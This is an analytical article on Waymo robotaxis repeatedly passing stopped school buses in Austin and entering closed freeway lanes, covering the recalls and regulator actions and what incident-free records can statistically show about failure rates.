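The school district in Austin, Texas, could check whether Waymo's software updates had worked because all 519 of its buses carried cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 20 November the district's lawyer wrote that Waymo's cars had illegally passed school buses five times since 5 November, when the company had reported that the updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, since the rollout took until 17 November. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo refused.

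In early December, the district provided a parking lot and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, too late to be explained by the rollout. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations since August.

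The later violations may have had a different cause. The recalled fault made cars set off again after they had stopped or begun to stop for a bus. But the district's transport director said that some cars did not stop at all. Correcting the ranking would not help a car that never started to yield. Waymo also told The Independent (*Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*) that it had collected data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that it was also looking into how its cars recognise a bus's signals.

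### A wrong answer from a person

The NTSB describes the January case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty Waymo car, approaching from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

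The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) attributes the violation to human error, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The assistant did give a wrong answer. However, the car's query suggests that the software's reading of the signals was uncertain, so perception may have contributed. Waymo had also designed the system so that one wrong answer could let a correctly stopped car proceed. If the software had detected the stop arms, accepting the answer was a decision error too, but the NTSB has not said what the software detected.

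In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether a repair had worked. The Straits Times reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the repair. This shows that the violations continued, but not that they became more frequent, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo completed the repair. If there were 10 incidents in those nine weeks and 15 in the next 30 school weeks, for example, 60% of them would have come after the repair even though the rate fell from 1.1 a week to 0.5. NHTSA is also looking for the causes of the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

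### Back onto the freeways, and off again

Waymo began updating its cars' software for construction zones on 16 June 2026 and resumed freeway service on 25 June, according to its amended recall report to NHTSA. By 29 June, every driverless vehicle had the update. The company also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned construction and to let remote staff do more if a car entered a construction zone.

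From 1 October, 11 Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). On 6 November Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain to reduce encounters with closures, but three days later three cars drove through coned-off roadworks. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dates a similar entry by three cars, near Burlingame, to 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. It is unclear whether the two reports describe the same event.

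On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions that followed the May incidents, CBS News reported. Waymo then stopped freeway service in other states too. On 19 November it filed recall 26E-086, which covers about 4,500 vehicles. Waymo was still working on the remedy and reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

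According to The Straits Times, Waymo said that in unusual circumstances a car may enter a closed lane and continue driving in it. The car could do this because it fails to recognise the closure, or because it recognises the closure but gives priority to avoiding something else. The June repair was supposed to improve both how the cars recognise closures and how they prioritise them. At least one of those improvements was therefore insufficient, or the cars had another fault. Continuing in the lane may be a second error, because a car that has entered a closed lane still has to choose a safe way out.

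The public record supports the following attributions.

| Incidents | Cause according to the public record |
|---|---|
| School buses, September to November 2025: 12 citations | Decision: Waymo's ranking of two rules |
| School buses, Austin, December 2025 | Unexplained |
| School bus, Austin, 12 January 2026 | A person's wrong answer, with the car's part still under investigation |
| Freeway construction, Phoenix, April 2026: 6 cars | Recognition: missed closure signs |
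| Freeway construction, Bay Area, 18 May 2026: 7 cars | Ranking, recognition or both |
| Closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026: 11 cars | Unexplained |
| Police traffic break, San Francisco, 6 November 2026 | Unexplained |

Only the first row clearly consists of decision errors. Waymo presumably has recordings that could settle some of the other rows. Replaying those recordings with the true state of the scene would separate recognition errors from decision errors.

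### What a clean record can show

After a repair, engineers may see no further failures for a while. How much this tells them depends on the number of encounters. If a car fails in a share p of encounters, and encounters are independent, the chance of no failure in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 encounters without a failure, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. A car that failed in 1% of encounters would still have a 5% chance of getting through all 300 without a failure.

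If the cars in the Austin parking lot passed the buses 100 times without an error, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 3%, provided that the passes were independent and resembled those on the road. But engineers would learn less from 100 passes of the same seven buses on the same day than from 100 passes on different streets, because the light, the layout and the buses would hardly change. Even if the passes were independent, cars with a true failure rate of 2% would have a 13% chance of completing all 100 without an error.

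If one failure occurs in n encounters, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so engineers would need about 470 encounters, rather than the 300 needed with no failures, to show that the rate is below 1%.

### Miles and encounters

Companies usually report their experience in miles. By July 2025 Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding 2 million a week, according to NHTSA figures in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). But miles driven without encountering a school bus provide no evidence of how a car behaves near one. The next table uses made-up frequencies to show what a million miles without an incident would prove about four kinds of encounter.

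| Encounter | Assumed frequency | Encounters in a million miles | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary junction | 2 per mile | 2,000,000 | 0.00015% |
| Stopped school bus | 1 per 20,000 miles | 50 | 6% |
| Closed freeway lane | 1 per 100,000 miles | 10 | 26% |
| Vehicle towed at an angle | 1 per 10 million miles | 0.1 on average | Practically none |

At the assumed frequency, a fleet driving 2 million miles a week would encounter 100 stopped school buses. If it failed in 1% of those encounters, it would commit about one violation a week, even though any single car would seldom commit one. NHTSA reasoned the same way in 2025, when it cited Waymo's mileage as a reason why "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high".

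Miles driven on old software may also be weak evidence about new software. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, raises this point in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. If the violations began with the autumn 2025 software, Waymo's earlier miles were not evidence of how that software would behave around school buses. If they had been happening all along, Waymo had either missed them or failed to act. Waymo's recall report supports the first possibility, at least for the fault it describes. Strictly, each release that could affect a decision resets n to zero. Regression tests can justify carrying over some earlier evidence, but only for the scenes they contain.

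A record can also look clean because nobody saw the failures. Koopman notes that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses have cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on witnesses. If observers notice only half of all failures, the upper bound doubles to 6/n. Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March has this weakness, and the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

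### Better than human drivers at what?

Waymo's main defence is its overall injury record. The company says its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians, than human drivers in the cities where it operates. These are Waymo's own figures, but NPR reports that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that its cars are safer. Waymo's crash rate per million miles is also falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' analysis of federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

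A reader who replied to Koopman made the best case for judging by this average. The reader argued that most people break traffic rules many times a day, and that if automated cars injure far fewer people overall but are less safe in a few rare situations, the trade-off may be worthwhile. On this view, the Austin district's request could have done harm, because it would have taken the cars off the road for more than eight hours each school day and some passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead.

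But Koopman describes narrower options. Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars during school hours, or used bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from buses. Either measure would have removed a known risk while preserving most of the average benefit. Koopman also argues that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, and that repeated failed repairs make it harder to believe the next announcement of a fix.

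This kind of risk is also hard to detect in an average. Suppose a car meets a stopped bus every 20,000 miles, passes it illegally 1% of the time, and injures a child in one of every 1,000 illegal passes. This would cause one injury per 2 billion miles, or about one every 20 years for a fleet driving 2 million miles a week. The fault would hardly change Waymo's injury statistics, which supports the argument that the fault does little total harm but also means that good statistics can't show it is absent. A fleet 20 times as large would injure a child this way about once a year.

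The two sides also disagree about school buses specifically. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers around them, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Koopman roughly estimated that the cars were perhaps ten times worse. The Austin figures can't settle this without a count of how many vehicles met stopped buses and how many of those were Waymo's. The district's police had issued more than 7,000 violations to all vehicles, including 24 to Waymo, or about 0.34%. Waymo's cars were worse than average if they made up less than 0.34% of the vehicles that met stopped buses, and better if more. A share of about 0.03% would match Koopman's estimate.

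Austin's police also pointed out that about 98% of the people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. Comparing a fleet with individual drivers is unfair in one respect, because a fleet meets far more buses than one person does. But the cars share their software, so a company can correct all of them after the first violation, while human drivers have to learn separately. Repeated violations of the same rule by a fleet are therefore harder to excuse than one would think from the raw count.

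The injury record is a good reason to let the service operate, but a weak reason to leave a known fault in place when a limited restriction would remove most of the risk. The choice of human driver to compare the cars with also matters. Five other vehicles passed the bus in the January case, so the average driver may be a low standard there, whereas the "competent and careful" driver in the UN rules would have waited.

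### Putting incidents into the safety case

A safety case can connect these incidents to the claims that they put in doubt. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, calls for such a case. For school buses, the main claim might be that the car stays stopped until the signals end. It could rest on four narrower claims:

- The car recognises a stopped bus and its signals.
- The decision logic ranks waiting above making way for other vehicles.
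- A mistaken answer from a remote assistant cannot release the car.
- The company would find out if its cars passed stopped buses.

Each claim needs its own evidence. The November 2025 repair addressed the second claim but could not prevent the January violation, which contradicted the third. If a safety case has no claim about remote assistants, an incident like this one shows that the argument is incomplete, and engineers have to add the claim as well as correct the fault. The fourth claim is also doubtful if the company relies on citations in cities where buses have no cameras.

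The developer should also decide in advance which results would make it restrict the service. For example, it might keep its cars away from school buses after any repeat violation until the new software had handled 300 varied encounters without a failure. Koopman asks for such stand-down criteria and suggests including people from outside the company in the decision. Without criteria set in advance, a company can reinterpret each incident after the fact. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison is relevant to the size of the risk, but it could also become a reason to tolerate violations.

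A regulator can instead set the conditions for lifting a restriction. California's freeway ban will stay in place until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV has not said publicly how many encounters it will require. After two rounds of corrective measures, a few weeks without an incident would be weak evidence, because cars seldom encounter closed lanes and the ban prevents them from encountering any in California without a person behind the wheel. Waymo says it will continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Those tests would be evidence about the software only if Waymo recorded what each car was about to do when the specialist took over.
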